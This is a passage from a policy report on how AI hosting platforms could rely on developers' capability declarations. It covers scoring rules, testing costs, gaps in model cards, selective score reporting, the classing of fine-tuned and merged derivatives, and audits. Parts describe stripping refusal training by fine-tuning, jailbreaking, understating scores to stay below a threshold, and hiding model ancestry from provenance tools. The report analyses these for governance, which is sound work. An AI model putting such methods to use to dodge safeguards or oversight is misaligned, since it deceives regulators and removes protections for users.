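The same answers can also produce very different scores depending on how the developer counts them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers calculated from the results how often it would succeed under different counting rules.

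| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score less than 7 points apart on a single try but 29 points apart when a model must get every variant right every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would score above a 65% threshold on a single try but below it if all four tries had to succeed.

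The gap extends beyond simple questions. On the 40 construction-finance tasks in *CFAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 67% of single attempts, but only 38% of the time when it had to complete the same task correctly five times.

How many attempts must succeed before a model counts as capable depends on the harm. Someone looking for a software flaw can run a model many times and keep the one attempt that works, so one success is enough. Consistent success matters more when the user cannot recognise a mistake, or when a company wants to rely on the model without checking its work. A declaration form should specify the required number of successes for each domain, because a developer hoping to stay below a threshold could otherwise choose the strictest requirement.

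The form should also specify how much reasoning the model does before answering. Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 tries right in 44.7% of families at high reasoning effort, but in only 8.0% with reasoning turned off. The form should also state how refusals are scored. Kelly and colleagues counted them as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on the strictest measure by 4.4 points. Counting refusals as failures makes sense in a test of reliability, but not in a test of dangerous abilities.

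### What testing costs and what a small developer can do

Testing costs range from less than a dollar to millions of dollars. The table combines estimates from *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), based on April 2025 prices, with figures from CFAgentBench, METR and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

| Test | What the price covers | Cost |
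|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | One run of the open-weight model Llama-3.2-90B | $0.57 |
| Cybench, cyberattack tasks | One run of the same model | $2.26 |
| CFAgentBench, finance tasks | Five runs of an open-weight model | $0.78–$2.98 |
| GAIA, tasks for a general assistant | One run, depending on the model and its tools | $7.80–$2,829 |
| PaperBench, reproducing research papers | One run, including grading | About $9,500 |
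| Biology trial by Hong and colleagues | 153 participants over eight weeks | $1.9 million |

For simple question-and-answer tests, running more questions costs very little. At its price per question on the 198-question GPQA Diamond, Llama-3.2-90B could answer the 1,006 questions in the earlier example for about $3. Good questions are much harder to get, especially in dangerous fields, where experts have to write them. METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. A regulator that wanted clear results near a threshold would probably have to pay for large question sets itself.

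Thorough elicitation is also expensive because it can use so many tokens. One attempt at each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, at the full 50 million tokens per task, would use up to 3.55 billion tokens. That would cost roughly $270 to $1,040 at the prices CFAgentBench reports for open-weight models, and the UK institute made five attempts at each task.

Developers can shorten some simple tests with little loss of accuracy. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, researchers cut one benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Tests in which a model works through many steps are harder to shorten, and the best general method makes them only two to three and a half times cheaper. *PACE* (2026) instead predicts a model's scores on four such tests from its answers to simpler questions, at less than 1% of the cost of running the tests in full. The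 predictions are off by just under 4 points on average, which is close enough to choose models for a full test but not to tell a score of 62% from one of 65%.

A lack of skills can be a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. Tests that let a model run programs need an isolated computer environment, and someone has to read the records to see whether the model failed, refused or cheated. METR considers the need for skilled staff the main barrier to human trials, and the biology trial took four people more than a year.

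A hobbyist with a small text model can realistically run ready-made, automatically graded tests in each required domain, including a short cyberattack test, and report the settings and confidence intervals. These results should be enough for a model that scores far below the threshold, but they are much weaker evidence for one close to it, which would need longer runs, further training and perhaps outside testers. The image adapter trained on one person's photographs doesn't need a benchmark, because a moderator will already review it based on the answer about its training data.

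Small developers could also compare their model with one that has already been thoroughly assessed. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lets signatories treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores at most negligibly higher than a reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks. This applies only if they also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

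A platform could adapt this for uploads by naming a few open-weight reference models. Developers would run their own model and a reference model on the same questions with the same settings, which generally gives a more precise comparison than two separate tests. But the method would not suit a model with a high-risk speciality, even if its general scores were lower than the reference model's.

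## How complete and accurate developers' own declarations are

A platform that relies on declarations sees only what developers write about their tests. A declaration can leave fields empty, make claims nobody can check, or make false claims. Researchers have looked for empty fields in hundreds of thousands of model cards, and they have recently begun to measure how many published scores outsiders could reproduce. There is far less evidence on how many scores are false, and almost all of it comes from voluntary cards, whose developers had no threshold to avoid.

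### Empty fields

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Almost all of them (99.6%) had a model card, and 85% stated a licence. Safety-specific content appeared in 75.2%, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy.

The researchers searched the cards for keywords in categories taken from a NIST risk framework. They found keywords about information security in 288 cards and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 256. But the weapons list includes every word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that advertises a model's "coding capabilities" would count as mentioning weapons. A sentence admitting that nobody had tested the model for dangerous chemistry would count as much as a full test report. At best, keyword counts show that a card mentions a subject, not whether its statements are true.

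*Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) covered most of the platform and applied a stricter standard. Hugging Face hosted 700,072 repositories in June 2024, and the researchers identified 456,545 of them as usable models with public files. Their software checked whether developers had filled in the relevant sections of the card, ignoring placeholder text such as "More information needed", which some training tools insert automatically. Developers had documented evaluation for only 15.9% of the models, and risks or limitations for only 2.2%.

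By screening out the placeholders, Chakraborti and colleagues found a much lower rate of risk documentation than an earlier survey by Liang and colleagues (2024) had reported, even when they calculated the rate in the same way. The earlier survey covered 32,111 model cards and also found that developers described limitations and evaluation poorly.

Some model cards also have section headings with no relevant content under them. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) checked 378 Hugging Face cards for the sections a model card should contain. On average, 17.4% of these sections had content that matched their purpose, 2.3% had content that did not, and 8.8% had a heading with nothing under it. The rest were apparently missing.

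Estimates of how many developers document risks therefore vary widely with the sample and method. The table includes a small sample from *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what popular Hugging Face models have in common.

| Study | Models | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded, January 2026 | Safety-specific content | 75.2% |
| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular models | Content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |
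| Chakraborti and colleagues | 789 open-source models on a leaderboard | Risk section with real text | 8.7% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 7,092 models with public training data and known size | Risk section with real text | 7.9% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models, June 2024 | Risk section with real text | 2.2% |

Popular models probably have fuller cards than the rest, although the looser criteria explain some of the gap. Within the top 500, however, Chae and colleagues found that downloads did not predict how much a card contained about governance, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² < 0.01). The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many safety keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

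*Learning From the Best* does find an association between documentation and popularity, but for different content. The features that recur in its results are card length, code examples, and links to papers and software, all of which mainly help people use a model. Of the 18 popular cards it examined, 17 had a block of code.

Competition may discourage developers from documenting risks. Among the 789 leaderboard models, Chakraborti and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds of documenting risks. For a model with an average 8.7% chance of having a risk section, this would correspond to a chance of about 4%. This is a correlation among fairly few models, and larger models were more likely to document risks. Still, it is a concern for a system meant to find the most capable uploads.

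### What the largest developers leave out

Large companies have the staff to fill in a long form, but many choose not to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 pieces of information about their flagship models and business practices. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

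The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and added companies. Six of the 13 companies did not submit a report, so the researchers collected public information themselves. Some companies did disclose less, though. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the training compute of its model in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but not in 2025.

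Compute is a particularly important gap because legal thresholds depend on it. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training runs used. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models that, by outside estimates, used the most compute. By contrast, 12 of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, which help to sell the models.

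Developers also leave fields empty because they do not know what to write. Tang and colleagues found that the developers they interviewed were unsure which properties of a generative model they could measure and who in the supply chain should document risks. Some of the developers questioned whether norms for responsible AI applied to open-source work.

Software that rejects blank fields would also need to reject placeholders and to distinguish "tested and found nothing" from "not tested". Otherwise, developers could enter meaningless answers in compulsory fields that they would have left blank.

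### Scores that nobody can check

A completed field may still be of little use if readers cannot tell how the developer got the result. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often relied on warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without describing the tests or the conditions under which safeguards failed. Nobody could disprove such a warning, and it would apply to almost any text generator.

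Published test scores have the same problem, even though they look more precise. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, testing tools and other public sources, and checked whether each record included the basic settings needed to rerun the test. For most tests, it looked for only two settings: the maximum number of tokens and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

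At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the token limit was missing for 95.6%. Omitting the token limit is serious because McFadyen and colleagues found that raising it substantially increased scores on some benchmarks. For tests in which a model works through many steps with tools, every record lacked both the evaluation's plan and its limits. Most practical tests of cyberattack ability involve such multi-step work.

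Developers' own reports were less complete than outsiders'. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none. The database may miss settings that a developer published elsewhere, so these figures cover only the public records that Reuel and colleagues could process. But a hosting platform's software would have the same difficulty if developers put the settings in a separate document.

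The transparency index shows a similar gap at large companies. Of the 12 that published capability evaluations, only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model had memorised some of the answers.

Some published scores are ambiguous even to specialists. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a paper on training an open language model, compares its results with other developers' published figures. The card for one model from the company Sarvam lists the model's score on AIME 25, a mathematics competition, as "88.3 (96.7)". The row label mentions tools, but the card does not specify which number is the score without them. If the threshold were 90, the model's class would depend on how a reader interpreted the brackets.

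The same paper found that NVIDIA had published win rates for two models without naming the judge or the baseline model. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, often another language model, prefers one model's answers to those of a baseline. Readers who don't know the baseline can't tell whether a win rate of, say, 70% is good.

Developers also often compare scores from different tests. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. Only eight re-ran the competing models under a single set-up, while 22 copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports. Eight included a third-party evaluation. Small developers comparing an upload with a reference model would need to test both under the same set-up, which most of these teams did not do.

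### How often reported scores are wrong

Showing that a score is false requires repeating the test under the developer's conditions. Few studies have tried this for many model cards, and none appears to have tried it for the dangerous capabilities of hosted generative models.

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) tested 500 Hugging Face models and compared their F1 scores, a common measure of classification performance, with those reported in their model cards. Discrepancies can have innocent causes, such as a developer having tested on a different part of the dataset. The study found only a weak correlation between how comprehensive a card was and how well the model performed, so a thorough card is poor evidence of a good model. Chae and colleagues cite another study of Hugging Face, by Jiang and colleagues (2023), which found a significant gap between the performance that providers claimed and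 what users got in practice.

Comparing results from different testers is easier than repeating a test, but it does not show who is right. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs had a score from only one party, so there was usually nothing to compare. Where several parties had reported, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold for 7.2% of pairs. In 94 of 181 groups of results where several organisations had used the same metric, the scores differed by more than that threshold. The organisations may have used different prompts or token limits, and the threshold does not allow for chance variation. These disagreements are a reason to investigate, but they do not show how many developers reported false scores.

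A re-run can easily make an honest developer's declared score look false if it omits the setup the model needs. MTEB is a benchmark for embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. According to *Maintaining MTEB* (2025), its leaderboard used to take scores from Hugging Face model cards but later switched to a central collection of verified results. Some models turned out to need a short prefix, such as "query:", before each text, while others needed different prompts for different tasks, or special settings.

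When first re-run, the BGE family of models performed significantly worse than its developers had reported. The maintainers reproduced the reported results after adding support for prefixes. A platform that had treated the first re-run as proof would have punished the developers for a mistake in its own test. This is another reason to require declarations to include the test settings, even when no one intends to check every score.

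Developers can also mislead without reporting anything false. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models with many plausible prompts and compared the results with the developers' published scores. For most models, the published score was above the median for those prompts. The researchers call selective reporting of a favourable prompt "prompt hacking", but note that it need not be deliberate. A developer may publish the result of the prompt that worked best during development.

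Developers have similar freedom in choosing a training run. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) looked at cards from the 5,000 most-downloaded fine-tuned language models in October 2026. Only three of the cards it examined, or 1.5%, reported results from more than one training run. Two cards stated that the released model was the best of three runs. Other developers may have released their best run without saying so. If they chose it by its score on the reported benchmark, that score probably slightly overstates the model's performance.

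All these practices tend to inflate scores, because high scores currently attract users. Under a capability threshold, developers could use the same freedom to report low scores. Suppose a model scores between 58% and 68% on a cyberattack test, depending on the prompt, and the threshold is 65%. A developer could truthfully report 68% to gain publicity or 58% to avoid the high-impact class.

Even if there were evidence that developers rarely invent scores today, it would not show that their declarations would be reliable if used for regulation. The form would need to limit in advance how developers choose which score to report, for instance by requiring the highest score from a fixed set of prompts. Chae and colleagues argue that selective disclosure becomes harder when a model's card, use policy and licence all have to agree. That could expose contradictions about permitted uses, but it would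 not help check a suspiciously low score, because a licence contains no test results.

### What happened when an app store made declarations compulsory

Privacy labels in Apple's App Store are an example of compulsory self-declaration. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect and how they use it. Like a capability declaration, the label comes from the developer and appears next to the product on a platform with a huge number of uploads.

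Apple's requirement that apps carry privacy labels did not quickly produce complete information. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (Balash, Ali and Wu, 2022) draws on almost weekly snapshots of more than 1.6 million apps, taken between July 2021 and October 2022. Nearly two years after the requirement began, only 70.1% of apps had a label. Most of the growth came from new apps, and few older apps added labels. A hosting platform that asked only new uploaders for declarations could similarly have millions of models without them.

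Nearly all apps with a label kept the same one throughout the study, and those that changed it tended to declare more data collection than before. Balash and colleagues suggest that developers may set the label once and forget it. These findings concern completeness and upkeep, and an unchanged label may still be accurate.

*Lalaine* (2022) checked the accuracy of privacy labels by comparing those of 5,102 iOS apps with the apps' code and data flows. It found labels that did not match the apps' behaviour and analysed the causes. False labels can do more harm than missing ones, because they may persuade people who care about privacy to download an app that collects a lot of data.

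*Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) compared apps' labels with their privacy policies, then recorded the network traffic of 39 apps. The researchers chose these apps because their labels and policies disagreed, so the sample cannot be used to estimate an error rate for the whole store. In 24 of them, the policy mentioned collecting data for advertising but the label did not. In the other 15, the label declared tracking that the researchers could not find in the policy. They also found some inconsistencies between the traffic and what developers had disclosed.

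Some of the likely causes were mundane. Developers reused one privacy policy for several apps without updating it. They also had to declare data collected by other companies' software inside their apps, and Apple's exceptions for optional disclosures were open to interpretation. Model developers could easily make similar mistakes, because they copy cards from one version to the next and many build on models whose training they know little about. Penalties for lying would do little to prevent such errors, but clearer questions and automatic reminders might help.

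Developers' declarations about a model's capabilities are harder to check than their declarations about an app's data collection. Researchers can record an app's traffic to see whether it sends a person's location to a server. A model's score depends partly on how testers elicit its capabilities, so if researchers re-run a test and get a higher score, the developer may only have used worse prompts. Researchers can, however, test open-weight models repeatedly without the developer's help.

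The incentives also differ. An app developer who admits to collecting data may lose some customers, but the label does not subject the app to heavier legal duties. A model developer near a capability threshold could gain much more from a small understatement. Most uploads would be so far below the threshold that their developers would gain nothing by lying, although they might still fill in the form carelessly.

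An app's label becomes outdated when the developer changes the app or how it handles data, but a capability declaration can become outdated even if the weights stay the same, as users find better prompts and build better tools. Asking developers to reconfirm their old answers would not reveal this, so someone would have to rerun the tests with current methods.

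## Fine-tuned, merged and compressed copies of models

A capability declaration describes one set of weights, but people often alter a model they have downloaded and upload the result as a new one. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) counted 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face on 3 February 2026 and found a recorded parent for 750,495 (29%). The true share of derivatives is probably higher, because uploaders do not have to name a parent.

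A few model families have especially many derivatives. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's models in its August report, with roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appearing every day. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice as many. Alibaba may include copies on other platforms or define derivatives more loosely.

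### What each method does to a model

Five methods account for most derivatives. The table gives their typical effects, with the counts by Wei and colleagues, whose categories overlap slightly.

| Method | Models recorded | Capabilities | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 243,502 | Adds or strengthens some, may weaken others | Can add, weaken or remove them |
| Adapter | 270,177 | Usually adds a narrow skill, subject or style | Can add, weaken or remove them |
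| Merging | 14,455 | Combines the parents' abilities, unevenly | Can dilute them if one parent lacks them |
| Quantisation | 124,908 | Mostly keeps them | Mostly keeps them |
| Distillation | Not counted | Passes on part of another model's abilities | Passes them on only if the training examples include refusals |

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data and can change every weight. Developers usually use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so someone else can undo that training with more fine-tuning.

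An adapter adds a small set of new weights to a parent model and leaves the original weights unchanged. One common type represents the change to a large grid of weights as the product of two thin grids. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, but an adapter with two grids of 4,096 by 16 needs only about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Adapters therefore take fewer computing resources to train and share than full copies of the model, but they work only with their parent.

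Merging combines the weights of several models without further training. In the simplest case, each new weight is an average, such as 60% of the weight in one model plus 40% of the corresponding weight in another.

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Reducing a model with 70 billion parameters from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks it from 140 gigabytes to about 35. The rounding may make the model less accurate and adds no capabilities, but many more people can then run it on their own hardware.

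Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher". The student may learn much of what the teacher can do without containing any of its weights.

### Inheriting a class or testing again

The easiest rule to apply would give each derivative its parent's class. This works well for quantised copies, whose abilities rarely exceed the parent's. It also works for fine-tunes that only remove refusals, provided the parent's declaration covered what the model could do when it didn't refuse. The derivative is easier to misuse, but the capabilities declared for the parent are still correct for it.

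Letting a derivative inherit its parent's class doesn't work when the derivative gains a dangerous ability. GPT-4chan was fine-tuned from an ordinary text generator, and an ordinary model's class would also be wrong for a copy fine-tuned on exploit code. A merged model could take the highest class among its parents, but their combined skills might still let it do more than any of them could alone.

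The rule can also put a model in too high a class. For example, a developer might use further training to remove knowledge of chemical weapons from a high-impact model. Since others may be able to restore that knowledge, the developer should have to provide evidence before the platform lowers the class.

Reassessing every upload would avoid these errors if the tests were good enough, but that would take a lot of testing. According to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*, the number of public model repositories grew by about 530,000 between January and August 2026, or about 2,500 a day.

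Computing power may not be the main obstacle. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* found that a full audit of fine-tuning recipes like its own took minutes to hours of compute. At one hour per upload, about 100 machines running continuously could audit 2,500 models a day. Thorough tests of cyberattack ability would take much longer, and small developers would still need the skills to run them.

If every upload needed a model card and self-assessment, most of the effort would go to little-used models, as it would if every model were audited. *Learning From the Best* found 967,002 Hugging Face repositories that were at least six months old and at least 300 mebibytes in size, and about 93% of them had one like or none.

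The third rule, reassessment only after a substantial change, would require far fewer tests, but it needs a definition of "substantial". The AI Act defines a substantial modification of a high-risk system as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues point out in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025) that this definition does not transfer directly to general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose.

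The EU's Machinery Regulation has a more suitable test. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), the test is whether an unplanned change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. A platform could apply it to a model without knowing the model's purpose, but someone would still have to measure the hazard.

A list of methods would be easier to apply. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that treats system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and larger fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback and jailbreaking (bypassing a model's safeguards) as substantial. The proposal usefully covers jailbreaking, which can be very cheap. However, the uploader would have to decide whether a fine-tune was minor, and would have a reason to say it was. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025)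 describes a similar tactic for high-risk systems, in which a company could change a system's behaviour through prompts instead of fine-tuning and argue that it had not substantially modified the system.

### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models treat someone who modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They judge this mainly by compute, with the "indicative criterion" that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

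Suppose the parent is the dense model from the earlier compute examples, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Its training used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is:

6.3 × 10^24 ÷ 3 = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

If the modifier trains all the weights, the same compute formula applies to the parent and the modification. The number of parameters cancels out, so the threshold is one third of the number of tokens used to train the parent, or 5 trillion.

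| Modification | New tokens | Compute | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small set of harmful conversations | 10 million | 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.0002% |
| Large collection of exploit code | 20 billion | 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.4% |
| Modification at the threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 100% |

Ten million tokens could contain many thousands of conversations that teach a model to answer requests it used to refuse. One chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could finish this training in about three hours, but it would need about 166 years to reach the compute threshold. Merging and quantisation can be done without training compute, so a merged model could gain a dangerous combination of skills without ever reaching the threshold.

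The Commission used a relative threshold to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would also have a limit of 5 trillion new tokens. But the amount of new data is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that such thresholds miss inexpensive changes that increase risk, such as light fine-tuning to remove safeguards, and that developers can stop just below the limit.

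The guidelines leave some room for other evidence, since the compute figure is only indicative and the underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes the model. In practice, a modifier who relies on the figure will rarely become a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional, and the guidelines say that few current modifications may qualify. The Commission expects the number to grow as people use more compute to modify models.

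A modifier who doesn't know the original compute and cannot estimate it must use a fallback threshold, which is one third of 10^25 FLOP if the parent has systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) otherwise. The parent in the example is below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. Unless it is classed as having systemic risk for another reason, the fallback would reduce the limit on new tokens from 5 trillion to about 79 billion. The rule can therefore be about 63 times stricter for modifiers when developers keep the parent's compute secret.

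Even a modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and its data, unless the parent model has systemic risk. In that case, the new model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the modifier takes on the full duties for models with systemic risk.

The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change systemic risk. This implies that smaller changes are more predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt this. They know of no technique that can establish in advance the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and they do not expect one soon.

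### Judging a derivative by how its behaviour changed

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the change in behaviour directly or predicting it from facts such as the fine-tuning method, data and compute. They set no threshold for either approach because they consider choosing one a legal and policy decision.

A direct comparison of a parent model and its derivative can use overall scores or individual answers. Suppose both models answer 120 of 200 questions correctly, but each gets 40 right that the other gets wrong. Their overall scores would be the same even though they differ on 80 questions. Comparing individual answers would reveal the change, but a regulator would still need to know whether the 40 questions that only the derivative got right involved anything dangerous.

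*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example of how to document such a change, using a model whose rate of recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8% after fine-tuning. Someone relying on the model for medical advice would probably consider that substantial, but the AI Act's definition sets no numerical threshold. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, calls for guidance that might consider how much a model's behaviour has changed and whether someone has repurposed it for a high-risk use.

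The most practical rule for uploads would probably be to start each derivative in its parent's class and test some types further. Quantised copies could keep that class without further tests, while fine-tunes, adapters and merges of text models would be tested alongside the parent on a small set of dangerous capabilities, using the same settings. A rise beyond a set margin in any domain would require a full assessment. As with successive versions of one model, the comparison should be with the last fully assessed ancestor, since 7% of downloads go to models at least two derivations from the original, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

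### Lost documentation and hidden teachers

Inheritance also requires each derivative to link to its parent and the parent to have a useful declaration. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models and found that a parent's card was, on average, about twice as long as its derivative's. About 30% of derivatives had a card whose wording suggested that software had generated it.

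Legal conditions can disappear too. The licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 recorded links between models, often from restrictive to permissive. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms, which restrict sexually explicit uses. When derivatives of Gemma changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains those restrictions. If uploaders drop terms that a licence requires them to keep, they may also fail to copy a capability declaration. Software could copy the declaration automatically, but only if the uploader names the right parent model.

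Even a correct parent field leaves out teacher models, which causes the "hidden heritage" problem. Chae and colleagues point out that people who use the student model then cannot tell whether its refusals and values came from another system, or whether the teacher's data contaminated it.

If a developer declares that a model was trained on the outputs of a high-impact teacher model, the declaration should trigger a test but not determine the student model's class, because a student trained on a few thousand of the teacher's poems will not learn to write exploits.

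### Tracing a model's ancestry from its weights

Software can sometimes identify a parent model that the uploader left out. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares small samples of a model's weights with samples from 37 well-known base models. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative resembles its parent much more closely than it resembles an independently trained model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the tool takes about two minutes and reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full download of about 15 gigabytes. At that speed, four ordinary computers could check 2,500 uploads a day.

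In a test with known family relationships, the tool named the correct parent for all 13 derivatives and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With so few comparisons, the true false-match rate could still be almost 3%. If the platform made one such comparison for each of 2,500 uploads a day, it could wrongly accuse up to 70 uploaders daily.

Bin Adil and Aamir consider false accusations the worst kind of error, and the tool gives no firm verdict when the evidence is weak. They cite a 2025 dispute in which an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of a Huawei model and those of a Qwen model. Unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Qwen, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

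The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. If a merge is an average of its parents, samples of its weights are approximately the same average of the parents' samples, so the tool can solve for the proportions. For a model called Monarch-7B, whose creator had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool needs a list of possible parents, and if the list is incomplete, it may attribute part of the merge to more distant ancestors.

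The tool misses models that have been changed in other ways. It found no match for a model whose developers had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat it by rearranging the weights without changing what the model does. Distillation leaves no trace in the weights. Some methods compare models' outputs instead, but similar outputs are weaker evidence of copying than similar weights, because two models may have learned from the same public text.

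Reported accuracy also depends on how researchers determine the correct answers. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the parent field on Hugging Face as correct. That is reasonable for developing a method, but it excludes the models that most need tracing, those whose uploaders named no parent. Bin Adil and Aamir instead relied on developers' own reports and release notes.

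### Image adapters that depict real people

For sexual images of real people, a small adapter can matter more than the base model it modifies, because the base model may have many legitimate uses while the adapter is made to reproduce one person's face and body. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched the descriptions of models on Hugging Face and Civitai and found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96%, and some of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many descriptions indicated an intent to produce sexual images, though they do not show whether each person consented or what users made.

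Someone can train such an adapter with as few as 20 photographs in 15 minutes on a good home computer. At 10^14 operations a second, that is about 9 × 10^16 FLOP. If training the base model took 5 × 10^22 FLOP, one third of that would be nearly 200,000 times the compute used for the adapter. The base model would also have used too little compute for the Commission to presume that it was general-purpose, so the one-third rule might not apply.

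This adapter would also be classified as ordinary if it inherited its parent's classification. The upload questions about real people and their consent therefore have to apply to every derivative of an image model, even if the parent has already been fully assessed.

Platforms have found it hard to contain these models on their own. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 models that had previously been on Civitai. A ban on one platform does little if users can upload the same file to another. Platforms would need to share identifiers of removed files, but these would still miss a copy that someone had slightly retrained.

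The EU's ban on "nudification" apps covers services that undress people in photographs more clearly than it covers model files. The AI Act's prohibitions concern placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The Act distinguishes systems from models, which usually need other components, such as an interface, before people can use them. An adapter uploaded only as a file therefore probably falls outside the ban, although this would be harder to argue if the page included a working demo.

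The definition of placing something on the market creates another gap, because it covers free products only if they are supplied as part of a commercial activity. A company that gives away an adapter to attract customers could meet this condition, but a hobbyist who shares one anonymously might not.

The ban applies less directly to hosts. Under the Commission's guidelines, when a developer uploads a general-purpose model to another company's repository, the developer, not the repository's operator, is the model's provider. If regulators apply the same reasoning to prohibited systems, a platform that only stores the files would not break the ban. A platform that also runs the adapter and generates images for visitors is in a different position because it offers them a working system.

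## Independent audits and how they compare with self-assessment

An independent auditor can run the same tests as a developer and has no reason to want a low score. But the auditor may know less about the model, start work after its release or depend on the developer for money.

### The steps of an audit

An auditor must first decide what the audit covers. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) distinguishes three layers. A governance audit examines the organisation behind a model, including its procedures, incentives and division of responsibilities. A model audit tests the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it. An application audit examines a product built on the model, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot, and continues while the product is in use.

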